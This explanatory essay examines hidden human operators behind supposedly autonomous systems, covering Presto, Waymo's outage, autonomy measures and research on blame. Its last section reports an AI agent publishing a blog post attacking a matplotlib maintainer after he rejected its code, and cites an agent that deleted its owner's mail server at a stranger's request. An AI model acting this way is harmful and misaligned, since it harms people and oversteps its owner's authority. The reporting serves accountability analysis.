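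In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of accounts' posts to try to separate human from machine activity. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while prompts from its owner make the timing irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. A value near zero means the gaps are nearly equal.

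Li traced six of the episodes that had attracted the most attention and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Three came from accounts with irregular timing, one from an account with a mixed pattern, and two from accounts with too few posts to classify. Li also used a shutdown of the site as a second test, because owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Most of the first accounts to return had timing that had already suggested human involvement.

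But timing is only indirect evidence. A person can schedule their own writing to appear every four hours, and an agent can compose a post freely after its owner has told it to say something interesting. Owners also write the instructions that give an agent its personality, so an agent with perfectly regular timing may still be playing a part that a person devised. Language models plainly could have written the famous posts, but Li's results are a good reason to doubt that the posts arose spontaneously.

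### Why companies use unseen workers

Nate and Presto needed people because their software could not do the job. Human workers let both companies offer a service before the technology existed. Kelley similarly tested his calendar program from the next room before it understood English, but he was not selling it.

Human workers can also make a mediocre system accurate. In January 2022, a Presto executive told a colleague that "accuracy is not a major concern" with humans in the loop. The company planned to switch to its own technology only after it had "nailed" the human part. This made sense for restaurants, since a wrong order annoys the customer whether a person or the software entered it.

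Investors gave Presto and Nate a reason to hide their reliance on human workers. A company that openly paid people to type in orders could still have sold a useful service, but each additional order would have needed more staff time. Software can serve many more customers at little extra cost, so investors usually pay more for shares in a software company. Presto had made most of its money from tablets for paying at restaurant tables, and wanted stock market investors to see it as a fast-growing AI company. Nate sold about $42 million of shares.

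Companies may also use workers to produce data or to handle rare and difficult cases. Amazon's staff did both, labelling video to train the software and checking purchases it could not identify confidently. The telecommunications company in Gnewuch's experiment similarly sent employees the messages its chatbot could not handle confidently. Such help can remain worthwhile even when the software is good, because automating the last few cases may cost more than paying someone to deal with them.

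Better models have weakened the first of these motives for many products, since a start-up can now rent software that reads web pages, takes spoken orders and writes code. Companies have less need to have people do all the work, and more opportunity to use them for a small share of difficult jobs. Users are less likely to notice that kind of help because most of what they see is automated.

### How a temporary stage becomes permanent

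Companies often expect to need human help only until the software improves. Kelley, whose program handled only appointments, stopped intervening once his participants had stopped using new words. But a shopping app has to handle every website its users choose, and those websites keep changing. Similarly, the changes Amazon wanted to make to the layout of its Fresh stores would have required significant retraining of Just Walk Out. If each change creates new cases for people to label, companies will keep needing human help.

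Growth can also increase the amount of human work even as the software improves. Presto's newer version reduced the share of orders entered by workers from 100% to about 70%. If the number of orders had doubled, workers would have entered about 40% more of them.

The savings may not justify the cost of the engineering, either. Suppose a company takes a million orders a year, and each order that needs a worker costs 50 cents in labor. Raising the share that software completes alone from 30% to 40% would save $50,000 a year, which is unlikely to cover the cost of one engineer. At a hundred million orders, the same improvement would save $5 million. A small company can therefore have good reasons to postpone automation that a large one would pursue.

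When workers succeed, they also hide failures that would otherwise create pressure to fix the software, because customers whose orders arrive correctly do not complain. Once a company has advertised a high automation rate, an honest correction becomes harder, because the company has to admit that people do the work and that its earlier figures were misleading. Presto's executives discussed the problem for at least a year before the company corrected its filings.

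### Fraud, disclosed help and later review

Paying people to help software is not fraud in itself. Presto's workers entered orders in much the same way before and after the company disclosed their role in late 2023. The disclosure gave investors new information, and an analyst who followed the company learned from it for the first time how many orders people were taking. Drive-through customers had probably not read Presto's filings, so the workers may have remained hidden from them. A company can be honest with its investors while its customers misunderstand the service, or the other way round.

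Some workers review conversations only after they have taken place. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT users' prompts, sometimes including whole conversations. A contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises a set of model-generated replies. The aim is to improve later replies, for example by making the chatbot less sycophantic. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

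These contractors are not operators, because they do not write or approve the reply that the user receives. If every reviewer stopped working, the model's performance would not immediately change.

Users can still be badly wrong about who will see their words. Some of the prompts that Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep the contents to itself. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI uses software to try to remove personal information from conversations, but the company acknowledges that the software can miss some. They sometimes see a summary of what the user discussed earlier, which may include where the person lives. So a ChatGPT user may understand what the software can do but be mistaken about how private it is. A Nate customer, who was giving an address and payment details to unseen workers, was wrong about both the software's abilities and its privacy.

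## How does a hidden operator mislead those who oversee a system?

Users could not tell from a successful purchase on Nate's app whether software or a worker had made it. Overseers, meaning the regulators, evaluators, buyers and safety teams who judge or limit a system, can have the same problem with thousands of tasks when they see how each task ended but not whether a person completed it.

### What a success rate leaves out

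Suppose a machine completes a share *a* of its tasks alone, and operators rescue a share *r* of the tasks it would otherwise fail. The success rate that an overseer observes, *s*, is then

*s* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*

If the machine completes 80% of tasks alone and operators rescue 95% of the rest, the system's success rate is *s* = 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.99, so it fails on 1% of tasks. If the operators become overloaded and rescue only half of the rest, *s* falls to 0.90 and failures rise to 10%, although the software has not changed.

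An overseer who knows only that *s* is 0.99 can tell that *a* is no higher than 0.99, but it could be anything below that. Every system in this table succeeds 99% of the time:

| Completed alone (*a*) | Rescued by operators (*r*) | Failures if *r* falls to 0.50 | Failures with no operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 25% | 50% |
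| 0 | 0.99 | 50% | 100% |

Hiring operators can therefore look like technical progress. A company whose software stays at *a* = 0.80 can cut overall failures from 10% to 1% by hiring enough people to raise *r* from 0.50 to 0.95. Achieving the same cut through software alone would require raising *a* to 0.98. Staff cuts can also hide real progress. If *a* improves from 0.80 to 0.90, the software fails half as often, but if *r* also falls from 0.95 to 0.80, overall failures double from 1% to 2%.

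Incident reports have a similar gap. The machine with *a* = 0.80 would fail 2,000 of 10,000 tasks on its own. If operators rescue 95% of these, only the remaining 100 appear in a database of incidents. The reports may also omit what the operator did. Tesla redacted its remote operators' role in crashes until May 2026, and a video of the Austin school bus case would not have shown the agent's wrong answer. An overseer who does not know about the operator may demand a software update when the company needs better training, more staff or a clearer question on the operator's screen.

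### Larger fleets and new places

The same operators usually serve many machines, so *r* depends on how much help they all need. Suppose 100 machines each attempt ten tasks an hour and complete 80% of them alone. They send 200 requests for help an hour, the most the staff can handle, and the staff rescue 95% of those tasks. If the company doubles the fleet without hiring anyone, half of the requests go unanswered. *r* falls to 0.475, and failures rise from 1% to 10.5% of all tasks.

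Moving the machines to a harder city can be worse. If the original 100 machines go to a city where they complete only 60% of tasks alone, they also send 400 requests an hour. Failures rise to 21%, because twice as many tasks need human help and the staff can reach only half of them. A trial in the first city would have suggested a 1% failure rate in both cases.

A company can hire more people before it expands, but sudden surges are harder to staff for. Suppose each of 1,000 machines has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute, independently of the others. Together they average ten requests a minute and exceed 20 in fewer than two minutes out of every thousand, so a team that can handle 20 a minute seems to have ample capacity. But if a storm makes a fifth of the machines ask for help at once, the team gets 200 requests.

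### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a power outage affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog.

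Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic lights were out from noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests to human agents rose well above their usual number, and the agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

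Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this seems to confuse stops with cars. Waymo said ordinary traffic or other drivers caused some of the stops. The car drove on after more than 96% of all the stops, and people had to retrieve it in the rest.

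Whether the system performed well therefore depends on what counts as success. Over 96% of these stops ended well if a car only has to get moving again eventually, but for someone stuck behind the car, a stop of two minutes or more may be a failure. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo cars also blocked seven public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

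Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, out of caution. They had worked in smaller outages but became a bottleneck when many more cars were sending them at the same time. After December 20, Waymo said it was changing them to match its current scale.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage exposed a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. That fits the shortage of agents, but the software also determined when the cars asked for help and whether they waited for an answer. Waymo had said that its cars resolve most requests before an agent replies. An overseer who relied on that statement would have been wrong about dark intersections, where Waymo had designed the cars to wait for a reply.

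In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that another cause may have been a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can create longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so agents may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Waymo's account neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

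Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can also tell cars that a whole region has lost power. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a Waymo director told city officials that cars informed of an outage this way would not need to contact remote assistance about dark lights. This removes the bottleneck but also a check on the car's judgment. Waymo says its cars handled the vast majority of these situations successfully, but it would help to know how often agents had told a car not to go.

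### When the human backup is missing

Overseers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a competent person is ready to help when nobody is. Between about 3 and 8 p.m. on the day of the outage, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was supposed to help the city when a car got stuck, but the outage overloaded both the hotline and the remote agents.

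A warning had come on June 8, 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Checking only that the hotline existed would not have revealed this problem.

A backup person may also be unreachable. Smith points out that if the outage had cut off all wireless communication, the cars could not have received remote help. Other operators can be reached but cannot do what is needed, for example when a machine has to be stopped and they can only advise it.

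Even an operator with enough time and power may fail to catch a mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. People may overlook a problem because no alarm has sounded, or follow a bad recommendation that other information contradicts. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies create a false sense of security. An official who approves nearly everything may only be giving a bad algorithm the appearance of human judgment. Green argues that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

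His criticism applies more to some operators than to others. A remote agent who receives a question from a car knows that something may be wrong, but an employee who watches a system that is nearly always right has to notice the rare error unprompted. Automation bias is probably a greater danger for the employee, though a busy agent can also approve a car's proposed path without looking closely.

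Automation bias may also lower *r* as the software improves, because operators see fewer errors and come to expect none. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* rises from 0.80 to 0.98 while *r* falls from 0.95 to 0.50. The system still fails on 1% of tasks because the operators' inattention cancels out the software's improvement. A company should therefore test its operators again after a major software update.

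### What an overseer needs to know

Six kinds of information would help an overseer separate the machine's performance from the operators' and predict how both might change.

| Information | What an overseer can learn from it | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | How often the system uses human help | Unnecessary help, or different ways of counting |
| Who initiates the help | Whether the machine detects its own problems or a person has to notice them | Requests that follow a fixed rule, whether or not the machine is in difficulty |
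| Power to act or only advise | Whether an operator can stop a machine that is making a mistake | Powers that operators have never practised using |
| Systems per operator | How much spare capacity there is for a surge | An average that hides the busiest hours |
| Latency | Which problems an operator can deal with in time | Figures for the network delay that leave out waiting for a free operator |
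| Performance with operators withdrawn | What the machine can do alone | Easy test conditions |

The intervention rate would equal 1 − *a* if operators stepped in on every task the machine would have failed and no others. In practice, they give some unnecessary help, which makes the machine look less capable than it is, and miss some failures, which makes it look more capable. Waymo told the commission that, without an expert review of each stop, it cannot always be certain that remote assistance was needed.

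A test without operators measures *a* directly. Running one with robotaxis in traffic would be reckless, but a company could use a simulator or a closed course. An evaluator could also block a random half of the requests for help, which would halve *r*. In the original example, success would fall from 0.99 to 0.895. That drop of 0.095 is half the operators' contribution, so they contribute 0.19 in total and the machine completes the other 0.80 alone. For a low-risk service such as a shopping app, a company could test on real orders and complete the failed ones later.

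Little of this information is public for robotaxis. The companies refused to give Markey (2026) their intervention rates. San Francisco has no access to Waymo's detailed reports on stopped cars because Waymo claims they are confidential. The city therefore cannot use them to identify the fire stations or bus routes most at risk in the next outage.

### How developers report the autonomy of AI agents

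AI agents are programs that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks for a user. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of their autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that measure how well an agent performs. If someone is secretly helping the agent, its score measures their combined performance rather than what the agent can do alone.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information about 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025, for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They looked for information on 45 fields for each agent and found none for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Twenty agents had a documented way for users to pause or stop them, but four that ran autonomously had none.

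The index records which actions a user must approve, but it has no field for whether the developer's staff step in. The researchers did not test the agents, so an agent that relied on hidden workers could have the same entry as one that worked alone.

This omission is consistent with the index's definition of autonomy, which comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines five levels by what the user does. They range from level 1, where the user makes the decisions and the agent helps on request, to level 5, where the user can only watch the agent or switch it off. Nate's app would have scored highly on this scale because its customers only had to tap once. The levels are useful for deciding how much control to give users, but they do not measure how much human work a task takes.

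Levels of driving automation address this more directly because they depend partly on whether a car needs a person as a fallback. Companies usually describe robotaxis as level 4, meaning the car can reach a safe state without human help. Smith argues that a car might belong at level 3 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help when a human driver would not.

Feng and colleagues also propose an "assisted evaluation", which could reveal some hidden help. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it does not reach a chosen success rate, a standby user gives it more and more help in later rounds until it does. The first round measures *a*, as long as the developer's staff cannot help either. An evaluator cannot be sure of that if the agent runs on the developer's computers.

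Evaluators could run the agent on their own computers. They could also inspect its code, as *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes, including any parts that bring a person into the process. The code might show that the agent can send a task to a human worker, but not how often it does so.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which discusses AI agents for chemistry, suggests a simple measure of human involvement:

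*R*<sub>H</sub> = *N*<sub>gate</sub> / *N*<sub>decision</sub>

The measure divides *N*<sub>gate</sub>, the number of points at which a person must be involved, by *N*<sub>decision</sub>, the number of important decisions in the process. With five such points, a system that makes ten decisions scores 0.5 and one that makes 100 scores 0.05, even if both are nominally at the same level of autonomy. But the measure counts only mandatory involvement, so a system whose staff could step in whenever they liked, but never had to, would score zero.

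Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when the company's own employees used its coding agent, Claude Code, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures are better evidence of progress than a rising success rate alone, because the improvement did not seem to depend on more human help. They do not fit the formula exactly, though, because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks and the intervention rate is an average per session.

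Anthropic also found that, on complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, although they were more likely to let it act without approving each step. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. If so, a higher intervention rate can indicate better supervision rather than worse software.

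All of these people knew they were supervising an agent. Anthropic has much less information about products that other companies build with its models. It used Claude to classify individual actions in those products, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. This is probably an overestimate, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But Anthropic also says it cannot see human review that happens later in a customer's system. A model's developer may therefore not know whether a product built on the model depends on hidden workers.

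### Is the safety of the whole system enough?

In Koopman's view, a robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged together, which suggests that overseers do not need to separate the machine from its operators. A pedestrian is no worse off if a person in Michigan helped the car to stop. Publishing intervention rates could even do harm if companies responded by making their machines request help less often.

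The formula supports this argument as long as the software, the operators and the tasks stay the same, because *s* is then enough to predict how often the system will fail. A regulator deciding whether a service can continue for another month at its current size may need little else.

A regulator deciding whether a service can expand needs to know how much the service depends on its operators. If *r* falls by 0.10, the failure rate rises by 0.10 × (1 − *a*). This adds 0.2 percentage points for a machine that completes 98% of tasks alone, but five percentage points for one that completes half. Both machines could have a 99% success rate before the service expands.

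A good long-term record does not solve the problem either. Suppose *a* is 0.80 all year, and *r* is 0.95 on 364 days and 0.50 on one. If the number of tasks is the same each day, the failure rate for the year is about 1.02%, barely above the usual 1%, even though failures were ten times as common on the bad day. Failures may also do the most damage on that day. San Francisco's fire department received 58% more calls than usual in the 24 hours from the morning of the outage.

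To judge the whole system, an overseer should therefore see how it performs in its worst hours and when operators are overloaded or unreachable. A company could share these results without publishing its everyday intervention rate, which would avoid some objections about trade secrets. Waymo, for example, could show what its cars do in a simulated blackout if no agent answers for ten minutes.

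## Who is blamed, and who is answerable, when the operator is unseen?

Forty undergraduates each played a scavenger hunt with Robovie, the humanoid robot in Gary's videos. To win $20, they had to find at least seven objects in a room in two minutes. All of them did, but Robovie told each of them they had found only five. According to the University of Washington, a hidden researcher was controlling the robot. Most of the students argued with Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating.

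*Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports that 65% of the students held the robot morally accountable to some degree. The students held it less accountable than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine.

The researchers had planned the miscount, and one of them delivered it through the robot. So 26 students correctly believed they had been treated unfairly, but at least partly blamed a machine for what people had decided. Because no group knew about the operator, the experiment cannot show how much of the blame depended on this mistake. Some students may also have used "Robovie" to mean the robot and whoever was behind it.

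Blame is a judgement by observers, sometimes based on false information. A person is answerable if they owe others an explanation or a remedy, whether or not anyone blames them. The students blamed Robovie, but only the researchers could have explained the score or handed over the $20.

### How described autonomy moves blame and credit

People blame a robot more when they are told it is autonomous. Furlough, Stokes and Gillan (2019) gave 164 people written scenarios in which a human and a robot failed at a task, and asked them to divide the blame among the human, the robot and the circumstances. A robot described as non-autonomous got almost as little blame as the circumstances, while one described as autonomous got almost as much as the human. NC State's press release, *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, makes the slightly stronger claim that participants "usually blamed the robot"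 when they thought it was autonomous. Gillan told Inverse that the results were much the same for military, warehouse and medical scenarios.

*Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) reports an experiment that varied a robot's autonomy, prompted by observations of a hospital delivery robot. In a cooperative game, people considered a robot that moved autonomously more responsible for the task's accuracy than one that followed their instructions. Van der Woerdt and Haselager, who summarise this result in *When robots appear to have a mind*, point out that it concerns responsibility for an assigned job, which is different from moral responsibility. For example, a thermostat has the job of controlling the temperature but no moral responsibility for it.

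This pattern does not always hold. *Who is responsible?* (2025) cites another experiment in which participants attributed more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency, whether the partner was a human, a computer or a robot.

Gary studied credit, and in her second study she also asked about the hidden person. The 80 participants read either that Robovie acted by itself while an experimenter watched from a hidden room, or that the experimenter controlled it. They then watched the video of Robovie and Matt and rated, from 0 to 6, how much credit each party deserved for their overall contribution.

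| Who might deserve credit | Robot described as acting by itself | Robot described as remotely controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Robovie | 3.53 | 1.83 |
| The hidden experimenter | 0.85 | 4.13 |
| The robot's designer or programmer | 4.23 | 3.18 |
| Matt | 4.90 | 4.55 |

In hidden human operation, a person operates the system but people believe it is autonomous. Gary's figures suggest that the operator loses most of the credit under this belief, while the robot and its designer gain some. Real operators may get even less credit, since Gary's participants knew that someone was in the hidden room. A company that conceals its operators can therefore expect its engineering to receive some of the praise its operators earned.

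Gary also tested whether perceived agency explained the robot's share. People who read that Robovie acted by itself gave it a higher agency score (2.95 against 1.38 out of 6), and people who scored its agency higher gave it more credit. With agency scores held constant, the effect of the description on credit shrank from 1.70 points to 0.57 and was no longer significant (p = 0.07).

Perceived agency accounted for about two-thirds of the effect in Gary's data. She calls this full mediation, meaning that perceived agency explains the whole effect, but with only 80 participants the remaining third could easily be real. She also warns that participants rated agency and credit in the same session, so the results cannot show that one caused the other.

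In her fourth study, Gary interviewed 48 adults after they watched a longer video. Fifteen of the 24 who thought Robovie was acting by itself would credit it with specific ideas, compared with three of the 24 who thought the experimenter was in control. The groups differed less on whether Robovie deserved any credit at all (22 and 19 of 24). Sixteen people in the first group and eight in the second said that leaving Robovie's name off an award would be unfair to it. Only three in the first group and one in the second thought Robovie could experience the unfairness, so people can apparently treat a robot as deserving something without believing it would mind not getting it.

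### Does blaming the machine excuse the people?

*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) found no sign that blame for a company's robot replaces blame for its managers. In the first experiment, 145 people read short accounts of accidents, such as a factory worker impaled in the shoulder by a metal rod. The accounts were identical except that some called the equipment an "autonomous robot" and others a "machine". The robot label raised blame for the equipment by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, but blame for the manager in charge of safety changed by only 0.03.

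In a second experiment, with 143 people, participants again blamed the "robot" more, by 0.35 points. They thought that robots had more agency than machines, but that neither could feel anything. Like Gary's interviewees, they held a robot to a moral standard without believing it had feelings.

The third experiment described a military raid in which a robot fired its machine gun in unclear circumstances and a girl died. Half of the 282 participants read about a robot with better sensors, better navigation and less human oversight. They blamed the robot more than the other half did (3.53 against 2.95 out of 7), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they blamed the commanding officer (5.02 against 5.03) or the technical operator who deployed the robot (4.73 against 4.90).

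Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found more of a trade-off in blame between human and machine. Across three studies, 628 people read about a human and a machine that acted independently and contributed to the same harm, in driving, medicine or military decisions. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm and held both to the same standard. In the third study, more blame for one meant less for the other.

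These results may be compatible. Furlough's participants divided the blame among several candidates, which encourages a trade-off in which blaming one more means blaming another less, whereas Dawtry and Callan's rated each party separately. The human's role also differed. In Meier's study, humans and machines both acted, so either could be at fault, but a safety manager has the same duty to protect workers from a robot as from a loom. A hidden operator is more like the humans in Meier's study, because the operator's error and the machine's are rival explanations for the same event. If observers cannot see the operator, the trade-off should shift blame to the machine and the company whose name is on it.

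Most of this evidence comes from people who were not present when anything went wrong. Participants in the studies by Furlough, Dawtry and Callan, and Meier read vignettes, and Gary's read a description and watched a video. Only Kahn's students and Kim and Hinds's participants dealt with a robot themselves. Wallkötter's descriptions had no significant effect on people who met the robot, so labels may also matter less to someone who has just lost $20. None of these experiments measured how blame shifted when people learned after a harm that someone had been operating the robot.

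### Somebody acted, but nobody can find them

Philosophers have worried that when an autonomous machine causes harm, there might be no one to hold responsible. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The makers and users of a machine that learns cannot fully predict what it will do. It may therefore be unfair to hold them responsible for an act they could neither foresee nor control, and the machine can't be held responsible either.

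From outside, hidden operation can look like Matthias's responsibility gap, but a person chose to press the button or type the reply. Investigators can ask what that person knew and intended, as they would after any other accident. The gap here is missing evidence, and investigators can often close it by finding out who was on shift, whereas Matthias's gap might require new rules.

A company can benefit when people mistake a human-operated system for an autonomous one. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal article, argues that an AI system's autonomy protects its user, deployer and developer from liability because it obscures what they intended and could foresee. If a person was secretly steering the system, that defence relies on a false account of what happened, but an injured person who doesn't know about the operator has no reason to dispute it.

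*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about using groups of robots in emergencies, sets out Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's finer division of responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody can be blamed. In gaps of moral and public accountability, nobody can explain why something happened. In a gap of active responsibility, nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. If a hidden operator was careless, a true culpability gap is unlikely. The operator may also be able to explain exactly why they acted, if someone knows to ask. Concealment is most likely to create a gap of active responsibility, because a regulator who thinks that a machine works alone will not check whether its operators have enough training or sleep.

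Remote assistance can involve both problems at once, because a learning system triggers the request and a person answers it. Finding the person would explain the answer, but it may still be hard to explain why the software requested help or acted on the reply.

### Hidden operators and the moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to an Uber autonomous vehicle crash, the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Chernobyl disaster. It quotes Elish's argument that, because an autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification process recognised, the pilot was the only part of the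 system left to call faulty.

The same reasoning could apply to remote assistance. In the Austin school bus case, the remote agent's wrong "No" is the easiest step to call a malfunction. The wording of the question, the quality of the picture and the decision to rely on one person's answer alone are harder to notice.

Concealment protects operators from public blame at first, because the public cannot be angry with someone it has never heard of. But it does not protect them from their employer, who usually knows who was working and can discipline them privately. It may also hurt them later, because people who learn about an operator only through an accident know nothing about the thousands of requests that operators handled well or the conditions they worked in.

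Some of the experiments suggest how much blame a hidden operator might face once discovered. The technical operator in Dawtry and Callan's military scenario had only deployed the robot on an officer's orders, yet participants blamed the operator almost as much as the officer and far more than the robot. The credit given to Gary's hidden experimenter rose from 0.85 to 4.13 points when participants read that this person was in control. If blame changes as credit does, a revealed operator could quickly go from almost no blame to a great deal.

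The company also controls when the public learns about the operator. It can let the public credit the machine while things go well and bring up the operator when something goes wrong. It could do this without lying about any incident, since the operator's mistake may be real. Credit and blame would still be unfairly distributed, because the public would hear about operators only when they failed.

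### What operators can see, change and refuse

Whether an operator deserves blame depends on what they could have known and done. Presto's overseas workers read a transcript of each customer's order. If the speech software turned "no onions" into "more onions", a worker who had only the transcript could not have caught the mistake, even though they entered the wrong order.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* gives a more serious example, in which an operator approves a triage category (how urgently a casualty needs treatment) with no way to check it. It recommends logging both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it. It also describes tables that link a machine's actions to interface engineers, operators, commanders and organisations.

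Such a log could show which of several causes led to a wrong answer. If a remote agent had a clear view of a stop sign and ten seconds to look, the error was probably the agent's. If the sign was outside the picture, the people who designed the screen are more answerable than the agent. If the agent had two seconds because 40 other requests were waiting, the manager who set the staffing level is more answerable.

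An operator's responsibility also depends on their authority. An operator who can only answer yes or no cannot tell a machine to wait for a better view. Tesla's operators can take over the driving, so they bear more responsibility, though a delayed picture would partly excuse them. Van der Woerdt and Haselager list subordinates who follow orders at work among agents who act deliberately but are not fully responsible. The researcher who controlled Robovie was in a similar position. The miscount was part of the experiment's design, so blaming only the researcher would have been almost as mistaken as blaming the robot.

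Operators may also find it hard to object. Nate and Presto used workers in the Philippines and elsewhere overseas, where wages are generally far below American ones, and Nate's were contractors. Someone who can easily lose the work has good reason not to complain that requests are arriving too fast. Blaming a low-paid operator also does less for the victim of a serious accident, because the operator could not pay compensation and the employer or its insurer often could.

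An operator who has a clear view, enough time and the power to stop the machine is still responsible for carelessness, much as a driver is, and concealment may let that operator escape blame. The same records that would clear one operator could show that another was at fault.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change. *12th February 2026* (Willison, 2026) describes how the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because an AI had written it. The account presented itself as an AI agent named MJ Rathbun and appeared to run on OpenClaw, the software behind many of the agents on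 Moltbook.

Nobody claimed the agent at first. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called it an "alleged AI agent" and noted how much of the activity on Moltbook had come from people. Shambaugh therefore examined the account's public record, as he explained in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. No person works like that, so software was almost certainly running the account. But, as with Li's evidence about Moltbook, regular timing cannot show whether the owner ordered the attack.

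The owner came forward anonymously several days later and described the agent as a "social experiment". The owner claimed to have sent only very short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and not to have read the post before it appeared. The Decoder reported that the owner denied commissioning the post. But the published statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that the owner left out a "not", but readers can't be sure.

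In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without instruction or approval, 20% that its owner had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had been posing as an AI. His evidence against the last possibility is strong. The account produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them, in a style typical of AI.

It is much weaker at separating the first two, because an agent would write at the same speed and in the same style whether or not someone had told it to attack. The agent later apologised and made no further attacks, which is slight evidence that its owner did not want to cause trouble. Otherwise, a lot depends on whether one believes an anonymous person with an obvious reason to play down their part.

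The agent's statements did not settle it either. One comment from the account mentioned guidance from its owner but also suggested that the agent had deployed itself. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that agents' explanations of themselves are unreliable and that investigators should rely only on records captured by the underlying systems at the time. Several such records would have helped here:

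| Record | What it could show | Who would probably have it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between owner and agent before the post | Whether the owner ordered or approved the attack | The owner |
| Edit history of the file that defined the agent's personality | Whether the owner or the agent added lines such as "Don't stand down" | The owner |
| Prompts and replies stored by the AI companies | Whether the owner's copy of the messages is genuine and complete | Several companies |
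| Sign-in records for the account | Whether the post came from the agent's machine or another one | The site that hosted the account |

The first record would answer the main question, but only if its owner had not altered it. Shambaugh notes that even the personality file the owner released could be invented. The AI companies' logs would provide a check, but the owner had switched between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything the agent did. An investigator would have to obtain and combine the logs from each company.

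Shambaugh also suggested that someone could prove ownership of the agent by sending him a unique key privately and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would show that the person controlled the account, but not who had decided on the attack. Knowing the owner's name might not settle that either. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request and without the owner's knowledge, so a register of owners would have led investigators to the victim.

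Shambaugh argues that the degree of autonomy matters less than people think, because easy, untraceable harassment is bad either way. That is a reasonable view for the target of an attack, but the degree of autonomy changes what the owner did wrong. An owner who ordered the post used software to carry out a personal attack, while one who did not order it still told an agent to respond without asking and kept it running for six days after the post appeared.

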